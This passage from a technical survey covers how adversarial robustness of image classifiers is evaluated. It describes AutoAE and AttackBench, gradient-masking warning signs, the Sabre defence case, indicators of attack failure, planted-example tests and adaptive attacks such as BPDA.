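Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's components by hand. Liu and colleagues let an algorithm do it. Their method, AutoAE, starts with a pool of candidate attacks and an empty suite, and repeatedly adds the attack $a$ and number of iterations $t$ with the largest value of

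$$\frac{Q(S + (a,t)) - Q(S)}{t},$$

where $Q(S)$ is the share of images that the current suite $S$ breaks. The algorithm therefore looks for the most newly broken images per iteration. It stops when nothing in the pool breaks any more images or when the next addition would exceed a limit on the total number of iterations.

Suppose there are ten images, three candidate attacks and a limit of 150 iterations. Attack A breaks images 1 to 6 in 100 iterations, B breaks 5 to 8 in 50, and C breaks 1 to 3 in 50. The algorithm first adds B, which breaks 0.08 images per iteration, while A and C each break 0.06. It then adds C, which breaks three new images in 50 iterations, while A would break four in 100. Adding A would now exceed the limit, so the algorithm stops with seven images broken. A and B together would have broken eight within the limit, so adding the attack that breaks the most new images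 per iteration at each step doesn't always give the best suite.

Liu and colleagues prove that the suite's success rate is at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best that any suite from the same pool could achieve in the same number of iterations. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an attack added to a suite never breaks more new images than it would if added to only part of that suite. The guarantee is loose. If the best suite broke half the images, this one would be guaranteed to break only about 32%. The guarantee also applies only to the classifier and images used to build the suite.

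The experiments are therefore better evidence that the method is useful. Liu and colleagues started with 11 attacks, set a limit of 1,000 iterations, and built one suite for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2. For each suite they used a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and 5,000 training images. They chose older networks, ranked 49th and 14th on their respective leaderboards, to see whether the suites would also work on stronger networks. The algorithm removed redundant runs and kept four attacks for ℓ∞ and three for ℓ2.

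They then tested the suites on 45 of the highest-ranked RobustBench classifiers, including some for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The suites did at least as well as AutoAttack and another automatically built set of attacks on all but one classifier, and gave the lowest known robust accuracy for 29. But the improvements were tiny. On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers under ℓ∞, the suite lowered AutoAttack's robust accuracy figure by at most 0.09 percentage points, or nine of the 10,000 test images. The main gain is computing time, since a short, automatically built suite matched one assembled by experts. The results also suggest that AutoAttack was already close to the limit of what this family of attacks can do on such classifiers.

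### When the same attack gives different results

The quality of an attack suite depends on the code that runs it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results of AttackBench, a benchmark that ranks attacks instead of classifiers and covers 102 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks.

Published comparisons between attacks are often unfair because some attacks use far more computation than others. An attack may restart itself several times or search for good settings without the user noticing. AttackBench counts forward and backward passes through the network and gives every attack the same total. It also keeps the best adversarial example found during the run, whereas many attack libraries return the last one, which can be worse.

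AttackBench scores an attack by how closely its robustness curve approaches the lowest curve obtained by combining all the attacks tested. A score of 100% means the attack matched that lowest curve at every budget. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% when run from the public library AdvLib and 26% when run from another, ART. Cinà and colleagues say that such gaps often come from small details, like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. They also found that some attacks crashed under certain conditions and others numbered the classes incorrectly.

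Two evaluators could therefore both report that they "used Auto-PGD" and get very different figures for the same classifier. An evaluator can catch the worst errors by first attacking a RobustBench model with a known result. If the model's accuracy under attack is much higher than the leaderboard lists, the code or its settings are probably at fault. Evaluators should also report the library, its version and the number of passes per image.

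### Measuring how close a suite comes to the best known result

AutoAttack returns a robust accuracy but doesn't estimate how much a better attack might lower it. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues tried to estimate this using minimum-norm attacks and the scoring method from AttackBench. They ran a large pool of attacks on each classifier and recorded the smallest successful change that any attack found for each image. They call the robustness curve for these distances the attack frontier.

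The attack optimality index (AOI) compares the curve $\rho_a$ from one attack or suite with the frontier $\rho_*$:

$$\mathrm{AOI}(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\min}} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\min}} \rho_*(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\rho(0)$ is the clean accuracy and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero. Their product is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds, so the index is the area the attack removes divided by the area the whole pool removes.

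Suppose a classifier labels four images correctly and the pool contains only attacks A and B. The table gives the smallest change each attack finds, in steps of 1/255.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Area under curve | AOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 4.25 | 88% |
| Attack B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4.00 | 94% |
| Both (the frontier) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3.75 | 100% |

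The frontier reaches zero at a budget of 8, so an attack that never succeeds has an area of 8. Attack A's index is (8 − 4.25)/(8 − 3.75), or 88%.

The combined score of 100% for A and B means only that nothing else in the pool did better. If a new attack C found changes of 1, 1, 2 and 4, the frontier would move down and reach zero at a budget of 4. A and B together would then score 62.5%, even though their results hadn't changed. A high index is evidence of a strong suite only if the pool contains attacks that work on the classifier being tested.

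### The suites and how they compare with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues took 30 defended classifiers, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, and used 17 of them to build attack suites for the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The suites draw on seven minimum-norm attacks, all with the option of targeted runs and most with the option of random restarts. Their algorithm works like AutoAE but adds whatever most improves the average index per extra pass. They saved each suite at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. Each larger version contains the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 passes and continue later.

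They tested the suites on the other 13 classifiers. AutoAttack works at one budget at a time, so they ran it at ten budgets per classifier and joined the results with straight lines to get a curve. The table compares AutoAttack with the 12,000-pass suites. The last two columns show how many of the 13 held-out classifiers the suite matched or beat AutoAttack on.

| Norm | Mean AOI, AutoAttack | Mean AOI, suite | By AOI | By robust accuracy at the customary budget |
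|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 | 5 |

The suites clearly outperform AutoAttack under ℓ2, where even the 4,000-pass version matched or beat AutoAttack's index on 12 of 13 classifiers. The largest gap was on an ImageNet classifier, where the index was 93.7% for AutoAttack and 98.4% for the suite. At the customary ℓ2 budget, that classifier's robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the suite, so a difference of a few points in the index can mean a large difference in measured robust accuracy.

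Under ℓ∞, the norm that most evaluations use, the suites do better on most classifiers over the whole curve, but at the customary budget AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy on eight of the 13. Scionis and colleagues point out that their algorithm optimised the whole curve rather than this one budget. The mix of runs may also matter, since the ℓ∞ suite uses 8,700 of its 12,000 passes for random restarts and only 100 for targeted runs, while AutoAttack relies heavily on targeted runs. The average difference was only 0.2 points.

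The suites use a fixed amount of computation, which helps with planning but is wasteful on weak classifiers. AutoAttack needed about 200 passes per image to show that one CIFAR-10 classifier had no robustness at a perturbation size of 8/255. To plot a full curve of accuracy against perturbation size, an evaluator would have to run AutoAttack again at every size.

### Rankings without a fixed budget

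Scionis and colleagues also used AutoAttack to rank the classifiers at each of ten budgets. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 classifiers moved by at least five places between budgets. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two places. Some of this movement is probably noise, because the tests used 1,000 images and several classifiers were within a point of each other. But noise is unlikely to explain why so many of the CIFAR-10 classifiers moved by five or more places.

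Their alternative ranking uses a defence optimality index. For each image, they take the largest distance that any classifier in the comparison achieved under the 12,000-pass suite. These distances give a curve for an imaginary best defence, and a classifier's index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the best-defence curve. The index changes the order at the top. At 8/255, a CIFAR-10 classifier by Cui and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 67.8%, and one by Gowal and colleagues had 66.5%. Over the whole ℓ∞ curve, Gowal's classifier came first with an index of 87.7%, and Cui's had 83.8%.

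The new index avoids choosing a single budget, but it makes another choice by giving equal weight to every budget up to the point where the imaginary best defence fails on its last image. One exceptionally robust image can extend this range, possibly to changes so large that the original label may no longer be correct. The index also can't show whether a classifier is strong against small changes or large ones, a limitation that Scionis and colleagues acknowledge for the area under a single curve. An evaluator who knows which budgets matter in an application should compare the curves at those budgets.

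The index doesn't combine norms either. Gowal's classifier, first under ℓ∞, came 13th, 14th and 16th of 20 under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2.

Researchers can use the saved suites to reject a new defence quickly. If the new defence's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established classifier's curve after 12,000, further attacks can only lower it. Scionis and colleagues conclude from one such case that the new defence is less robust at every budget. They have shown only that its measured curve is lower, because a better attack might also lower the established classifier's curve.

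All the attacks in the pool need useful gradients, and Scionis and colleagues say that their suites can't faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients or contain steps without a derivative. Every attack could fail on such a defence. The frontier would then be far too high, and a suite could score close to 100% while missing most of the adversarial examples. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients and was the strongest of AutoAttack's four components on Xiao's classifier.

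## Finding out whether an attack has failed

An attack can fail because the classifier is robust on that image or because the search was bad. A bad search often leaves evidence that an evaluator can look for without having a better attack.

### Three kinds of masked gradients

Gradient masking is a common cause of a bad search. The adversarial examples still exist, but the gradients are useless for finding them, which can happen when the logits are very large. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studied defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. It called the effect obfuscated gradients and found three kinds.

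Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect. One cause is a step in the computation that has no useful derivative, such as thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves this code unchanged, so the gradient is zero, and the code jumps just above 0.7. The defence's developers built a special attack for such codes, which left a CIFAR-10 network with 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues instead computed gradients through a smooth approximation of the encoding, which reduced the accuracy to 0%.

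Stochastic gradients come from randomised classifiers like those in the previous section, where each gradient reflects only one random draw. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, randomly switches off some units in every layer. Its original evaluation used only a single gradient step. An iterative attack that averaged ten gradients at each step reduced its accuracy to 0%, again with perturbations of at most 0.031.

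Gradients can explode or vanish in very long computations. PixelDefend, from the same year, uses a generative model to replace each input with a more probable image nearby before classifying it. The gradient passes back through every step of the replacement, and each step multiplies it by some factor. If 150 steps each halve a gradient of 1, the result is about $7 \times 10^{-46}$, which single precision rounds to zero. If each step doubles it instead, the gradient exceeds the largest single-precision number after 128 steps. PixelDefend's developers dismissed an attack on the whole system partly for this reason and reported 46% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues kept the replacement step when classifying but ignored it when computing gradients, and brought the accuracy down to 9%.

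These three examples come from a case study of the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences there that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely. The seventh, Defense-GAN, which is related to PixelDefend, was partly broken and kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The remaining two defences were adversarial training, as proposed by Mądry's group, and a variant of it. The attacks did not lower their robust accuracy below what their developers had claimed.

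Masking can even leave a network less robust than adversarial training alone would. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under its developers' own attack, but only 30% when Athalye and colleagues attacked it. Adversarial training by itself achieves roughly 50%. They explain that the network had trained against the developers' weak attack, so it never learned to resist a stronger one.

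Nine defences are a small sample, and one of the seven was a method for detecting adversarial examples that its developers hadn't meant as a defence. But the researchers didn't pick out suspicious papers, so the result is some evidence about the quality of the evaluations that reviewers were accepting at the time. According to Carlini and colleagues, re-implementing the defences took five times as long as attacking them, which is a good reason to publish the code and the trained model.

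### Results that a working attack should not produce

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs. Most compare two attackers, one of whom can do everything the other can and more. If the attacker with more options does worse, that attacker's search has gone wrong.

- One gradient step succeeds more often than many. An iterative attack can reproduce the single step and then improve on it, so it has probably got stuck. A smaller step size may help.
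- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks. A white-box attacker can always ignore the gradients and run the black-box attack. The evaluation of thermometer encoding already showed this sign, because examples crafted on another network left 67% accuracy, compared with 80% under the developers' white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some images. Such an attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so adversarial examples certainly exist.
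- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss. Random changes succeed only when adversarial examples are plentiful, and a gradient attack should then find them easily.
- A much larger budget barely raises the success rate. It includes every change that the smaller budget allowed, plus many more.

With an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture the same grey, so robust accuracy can't exceed 10% with ten equally common classes. A higher figure proves that the attack failed, whatever the defence. Carlini and colleagues give a similar limit for ℓ2 changes on MNIST, where the median distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9.

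The other signs need some judgement. On the MNIST classifier from Mądry's group, Square Attack lowered accuracy two points further than AutoAttack's best gradient attack, so the gradient attacks missed some adversarial examples. But this gap is a much weaker warning than the 59 points between Square Attack and the worst gradient attack on Xiao's classifier. Carlini and colleagues recommend looking at the individual images that only the black-box attack breaks, to see what they have in common.

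These tests form part of a longer checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. For the random search, they suggest trying a few hundred thousand samples on each of about a hundred images, starting far from the original image and allowing only smaller changes after each success. If a defence is random, the evaluator can fix one random draw and attack the resulting ordinary network. If that fails too, randomness isn't what is stopping the attack. The evaluator can remove other components in the same way, and an attack that still fails when nothing meant to provide security is left probably has a fault. The evaluator also needs to test any newly designed attack on classifiers already known to be weak, since it's easy to design one that never works.

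Carlini and colleagues call the list neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation and warn against following it mechanically. Five years later, though, a reader could have used the list to reject a published defence from the tables in its own paper.

### Sabre: one line of code

Sabre is a defence that filters noise out of an input and passes the result to an adversarially trained network. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main computer security conferences, accepted the paper on it in 2024. Its developers claimed that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% at a budget of 8/255.

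Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, pointed out several warning signs in Sabre's published results. Accuracy was higher after 100 steps of projected gradient descent than after one step of the fast gradient sign method. Sabre supposedly kept 92.66% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to defeat any classifier by turning every image grey. On a dataset of spoken commands, its accuracy rose from 83.57% on clean inputs to 95.68% under a 20-step attack. When Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and a picture of the Sabre paper, and told it which part to examine, it identified the second and third of these problems.

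The cause was a line in the evaluation code where the developers had wrapped the filter in a function that replaces its gradient with the identity function's. This is a standard way to attack components that have no derivative, but Sabre's filter had one, so the wrapper replaced a good gradient with a poor one. Carlini removed the wrapper and reran the developers' evaluation. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, accuracy fell below 5%, and to 0% with 100 iterations instead of 7. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it was also 0%.

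The developers then changed the defence, and Carlini broke three further versions.

| Version | Effect on the gradient | Change to the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second: rounds pixel values with a faulty smooth function | Points away from adversarial examples almost everywhere | Add a wrapper around the rounding | MNIST: 21% attack success; CIFAR-10: 100% |
| Third: rounds values to eight levels | Exactly zero | Leave out the rounding while computing the attack | CIFAR-10: 0% accuracy |
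| Fourth: no rounding | Following it raises accuracy to 100% | Step in the opposite direction | CIFAR-10: 4% accuracy |

The 21% for the second version is not much of a success for the defence, because rounding MNIST pixels to black or white had alone held attacks to 13% in 2017. The CIFAR-10 result for that version comes from a network that Carlini trained with the developers' code, because they hadn't released their own trained network. He doesn't know why the fourth version's gradients pointed backwards, and says that the developers would not check the adversarial examples he sent them.

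Sabre's developers replied that clean inputs contain noise too, so a filter that acts more strongly on attacked inputs could make them easier to classify. This might explain a small improvement from random noise, but not why a search for errors kept finding inputs that were easier to classify. They said of the result at 0.5 that the grey-picture argument was sound in theory but did not guarantee that any attack would find such a change. That is true, but in saying so they conceded the point, because a figure that depends on an attack missing the grey picture doesn't measure robustness. They also considered gradient-free attacks outside their threat model. As Carlini answered, an attacker who can compute gradients can also ignore them, so the exclusion makes no sense for a white-box claim.

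### Passing the tests proves little

Sabre failed the tests very visibly. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) were worried about defences that pass the tests but still depend on masked gradients. Researchers had begun to check for the five warning signs, find none, and conclude that their defence didn't have this problem. Athalye and colleagues had never claimed that the list would catch every case.

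The counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network and learns during training how much to add. Its developers reported none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with and without the noise, and attacked both networks using projected gradient descent with ten steps and five restarts. They then repeated the attack on the noisy network, averaging 25 gradients at each step.

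| Budget | No noise | With noise | With noise, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

Under the ordinary attack, the noise seems to add 5 to 10 points of robust accuracy. Averaging the gradients removes the gain and leaves the noisy network slightly worse than the plain one. The same happened with the four other ways of adding noise tested on this network, at both budgets.

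The noisy network keeps the robustness it gained from adversarial training, so this error is much smaller than Sabre's. That may be why the five tests missed it. They check whether an attack has broken down, and this one still worked, though less well. Popovic and colleagues did not rerun the tests but relied on the original developers' report that the defence passes them, so the counterexample depends on that report being correct. Their advice to add averaged gradients to the tests is sensible for any random defence, though they admit this wouldn't catch every case.

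### Six indicators of a failed search

The warning signs appear in final success rates. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) instead checks, image by image, whether each stage of the attack's search worked. Each of its six indicators corresponds to a particular fix.

| Indicator | Triggers if | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the software can't compute it | Approximate the derivative of the component at fault |
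| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Average the loss over random draws |
| Silent success | The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a point that isn't one | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten iterations | Use more iterations or larger steps |
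| Transfer failure | The result fools a simplified version of the defence but not the full one | Attack every part of the defence, with a suitable loss |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

The second indicator compares the loss $L_0$ at the image with the losses $L_1, \dots, L_s$ at the nearby points:

$$V = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right).$$

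$V$ averaged 0.41 for the k-winners-take-all defence from the section on transfer and 1 for a defence that randomly transforms its input, but stayed below 0.04 for the other classifiers. Any threshold between 0.1 and 0.3 would have separated these two defences from the others.

The fourth indicator uses the best loss found so far. Suppose an attack lowers its best loss from 2.0 to 0.5 in 100 iterations. If the best loss was 0.53 after 90 iterations, the last ten account for 0.03 of the total improvement of 1.5, or 2%. The indicator triggers, and the evaluator should let the attack run longer.

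Silent success comes from a programming fault. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the projected gradient descent code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, the four most widely used attack libraries at the time.

The order of the checks saves computing time. The evaluator tests for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on about ten images before running the attack, because either fault would make the full run pointless. After the full run, the evaluator checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, then repeats the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails and no check has found a fault, the evaluator attacks a few images with no limit on how much they can be changed.

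Pintor and colleagues applied the method to more than 15 models for images, audio and malware detection. The main experiment covers seven image defences whose original evaluations were wrong. For six of them, the table gives robust accuracy on 100 images under the original attack, under Auto-PGD with each of its two usual losses, and after the repairs.

| Defence | Faults in the original attack | Original | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired |
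|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| K-winners-take-all | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete, unconstrained failure | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | Incomplete, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
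| Detector that tests nearby inputs | Incomplete, unconstrained failure | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Detector with a rejection class | Incomplete, unconstrained failure | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The attack on the ensemble only needed to run for 100 iterations instead of 10. The seventh defence compresses images in JPEG format and adds a layer that makes the gradients misleading. Examples crafted without the compression mostly failed on the full defence, which is what transfer failure detects. An attack on the whole system reduced accuracy to 1%.

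Auto-PGD sets its step size automatically, but these checks are still necessary. Against distillation, the cross-entropy loss had no effect and DLR broke the defence, but DLR did much worse than cross-entropy against the two detectors. For the detector with a rejection class, the scores away from the training data are nearly equal, so the difference that DLR divides by becomes tiny. An evaluator who used only one of these losses would have badly misjudged at least one defence in the table.

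No indicator triggered for an undefended image network, an adversarially trained one, an audio classifier or a linear malware detector. Pintor and colleagues expected these evaluations to be sound, so the results suggest that the indicators don't constantly give false alarms. They then ran Auto-PGD on six robust classifiers from leading conferences. Unconstrained attacks failed on some images for every classifier, and Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable.

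That conclusion seems too strong for most of the six classifiers. It rests on ten images each, and for five of them only two to five images triggered the indicator. An attack with no limit on the perturbation can also fail in regions that an attack limited to 8/255 never enters. The sixth classifier is more worrying, because all ten unconstrained attacks failed and its measured robust accuracy was 90%. For the other five, the indicator is a reason to try another loss but not evidence that the measured robust accuracy is far off.

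Pintor and colleagues accept that their method finds only known faults, much as software tests cannot show that a program has no bugs. Even if no indicator triggers, a stronger attack may still exist.

### Planting an adversarial example

Evaluators rarely know which images an attack has wrongly failed on. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, get around this by building a classifier that resembles the defended one but certainly has an adversarial example for each test image. An attack that can't find it isn't strong enough to support a claim of robustness. For one image $x$ and a budget ε, the test works like this:

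1. Draw random points well inside the budget around $x$, and other random points exactly at distance ε.
2. Run all of them through the defended network, stopping before its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the inner points, including $x$ itself, and one for the points at distance ε. If it doesn't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits have the same range as the original ones, since their size can make an attack fail.
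5. Run the original attack on this new classifier, starting from $x$, and record whether it finds an input of the second class within the budget.
6. Try about as many random points as the attack used, as a control.

Every outer point from step 1 is an allowed modification of $x$ that the new classifier labels differently from $x$, so an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. The test keeps most of the defended network, including anything in that part that spoils the gradients. It also works for any kind of attack, whereas the six indicators apply to gradient attacks.

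The control is needed because if random points succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy and passing it is no evidence that the attack works. The test becomes harder with more inner points, with fewer outer points, or with a decision boundary closer to the outer points, which leaves less room for adversarial examples. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. The attack has failed if it never reaches that success rate, or reaches it only when random search does just as well.

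One defence kept 32.32% accuracy under its developers' attack, 8.16% under Auto-PGD and 0.71% under FAB. As the test got harder, the first two attacks succeeded less often, while FAB still found an adversarial example every time. The test therefore identified FAB as the strongest attack without using the robust accuracy figures.

The main experiment covers 13 defences from peer-reviewed papers. Eleven of the original evaluations failed the test, including those of two defences that nobody had yet broken. For one of these two, the attack found the planted example on only 4% of images. The researchers read the code and found that the network's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network, kept updating during the attack, so the attack was working against a changing network. After they froze the layers and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the success rate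 rose to 100%. The defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

The other defence used a detector, which the original attack did not target. Zimmermann and colleagues use two tests for such defences. In the first, the attack has to find a planted example that the detector accepts. In the second, it has to find one that the detector rejects, because an attack that doesn't take the detector into account might pass the first test by luck. The original attack scored 0.26 on the first test and 0.63 on the second. A new attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

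Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack pushed each image away from the label the classifier predicted, not from its correct label. On images the classifier already got wrong, this sometimes corrected the mistake. The error couldn't show up in the test because the planted classifier always labels the starting image correctly. In the other evaluation, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers couldn't make the test any harder.

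All 13 original evaluations were flawed, so the experiment shows how often the test catches a bad attack but not how often it would reject a good one. Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, although they had broken the defences they targeted. Zimmermann and colleagues take this as a sign that better attacks exist, which is plausible, but a test that is too hard would give the same result. A defence without a linear last layer needs its own version of the test, which may be difficult to build for some designs.

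### A front end that fooled AutoAttack

A suite that mixes gradient attacks with a query attack can still fail, even though masked gradients shouldn't affect the query attack. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) describes a simple way to defeat both kinds of attack.

Researchers took an ordinary trained classifier, froze it and put a small image-denoising network in front. They trained only this front end on adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the data and in extremely small steps. The front end barely changes the image, and the classifier's clean accuracy stays almost the same. The front end masks the gradients even though every part of it is differentiable and it has a direct connection from input to output, which normally helps gradients flow. The researchers found no numerical faults when they checked, and they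 don't know exactly why the masking occurs.

Their second ingredient is a random ensemble, which picks one of three such models at random for each prediction. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255. The last attack computes gradients as if the front end weren't there.

| Classifier | PGD, 50 steps | Square Attack | Attack that bypasses the front end |
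|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0% | 1% | – |
| One network with a front end | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random ensemble | 2% | 76% | – |
| Random ensemble with front ends | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end stops the gradient attack but has no effect on Square Attack. The ensemble stops Square Attack, since a score may improve only because a different network produced it. Without the front end, the gradient attack still works on the ensemble because its three networks share an architecture, so an example that fools one usually fools the others. Together, the front end and the ensemble block both attacks without making the classifier robust.

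Boytsov and colleagues tested their best ensembles with the version of AutoAttack for randomized classifiers and added Square Attack. The margins are 99% confidence intervals, and the last column gives the best results on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time.

| Dataset | AutoAttack | Attack that bypasses the front end | Leaderboard's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 74 ± 5% | 5 ± 2% | 71.1% |
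| CIFAR-100 | 54 ± 7% | 3 ± 1% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | 63 ± 9% | 0% | 59.6% |

By these figures, classifiers with almost no robustness would have ranked among the most robust in the world. RobustBench would have rejected them because they are randomized, but anyone can run AutoAttack on their own model and miss AutoAttack's warning.

In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, the networks had already undergone adversarial training at a small budget of 2/255, so they had some real robustness before the researchers added the front ends. This ensemble scored even higher, keeping 90.8 ± 2.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, but adversarial examples crafted on the network without its front end reduced that to 18.2 ± 3.6%.

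AutoAttack works on some random ensembles. Boytsov and colleagues also built ensembles from three different architectures, with adversarial training and no front ends. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of these ensembles to slightly below the average accuracy of the three networks attacked separately, as a working attack should.

The simplest tests would have shown that attacks on the models with front ends were failing. On the ResNet-18 ensemble, an attack that estimated gradients from queries left accuracy at 64%, while ordinary projected gradient descent left it at 89%, even though it had full access to the model. The accuracy of the models with front ends also fell unusually slowly as the budget grew, and it was still above zero at ε = 1, where the attacker can replace the picture with any other.

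## Adapting the attack to the defence

The attack that defeated the front end in the previous section computed gradients as if the front end weren't there. AutoAttack can't do this because it treats a defended classifier as a single function and can't isolate the part that spoils the gradients. A fixed suite contains only attacks its developers thought of in advance, so a defence with an unforeseen component may withstand all of them without being robust. The evaluator then needs an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

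### From the defence to the attack

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, explain how to design one. Earlier papers had mostly shown only the finished attack, so they also recorded their initial guesses and the attempts that failed. An evaluator can follow roughly the same steps:

1. Read the paper and then the code, and list reasons why the developers' attacks might have failed on a classifier that isn't robust.
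2. Find the component that the claim depends on, by testing each part alone or attacking the system without it.
3. Write a loss that covers everything the attack has to fool, with as few terms as possible.
4. Choose a search method that can optimise this loss.
5. Find out where the search gets stuck, revise the loss or the method, and try again.

The component that an attack has to work around can be trivial. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied represents classes by error-correcting codes, and one of its last steps computes $\log(\exp(y))$. This equals $y$, so the step does nothing except make the gradients numerically unstable. Removing this step was enough to break the defence.

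The loss in step 3 should be consistent, meaning that a higher value always makes for a stronger attack. Cross-entropy often isn't consistent when the system includes a detector, because the most confident errors may be the easiest to detect. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) describes a defence for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The defence modifies the model and rejects an input $x$ if a detector score $p(x)$ exceeds a threshold τ. Its adaptive test maximises

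$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) - \beta \max\big(p(x) - \tau,\, 0\big).$$

The second term, weighted by β, penalises only inputs that the detector would reject. With β = 0, which ignores the detector, the defence had 39.6% robust accuracy on ImageNet. This fell to 27.2% with β = 0.1 but was 34.7% with β = 1, because the attack then gave too much weight to avoiding the detector relative to causing an error. An evaluator who tried only β = 1 would have overstated robustness by at least 7.5 points, so it is safer to try several weights.

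### Steps without a usable gradient

Suppose a defence applies a step $g$, such as rounding or denoising, to the input and passes the result to a network $f$. Software computes the gradient of $f(g(x))$ with a forward pass, which computes the output, and a backward pass, which multiplies the derivatives of all the steps from the output back to the input. If $g$ has no usable derivative, the backward pass fails at that step.

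Athalye and colleagues get round this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker finds a differentiable function $h$ that behaves much like $g$. The forward pass still uses the real $g$, but the backward pass uses the derivative of $h$:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \;\approx\; J_h(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u f(u)\,\Big|_{u = g(x)},$$

where $J_h$ is the table of derivatives of $h$. Many defences change the input only slightly, so that $g(x) \approx x$. The attacker can then use $h(x) = x$, whose derivative is 1, and the formula reduces to the gradient of the undefended network at the point $g(x)$.

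If the linear classifier from the first section, with weights (2, −1, 0.5), rounds each input value to the nearest tenth before classifying it, ordinary PGD never moves, because rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. BPDA ignores the rounding on the backward pass and recovers the gradient (2, −1, 0.5). Even steps of 0.03 work. Rounding cancels the first step, but the attacker continues from the unrounded input, so after two steps the change is 0.06, which is enough to change the rounded value.

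The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients. It also usually works better when the real $g$ is kept on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation of $g$ on both passes, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

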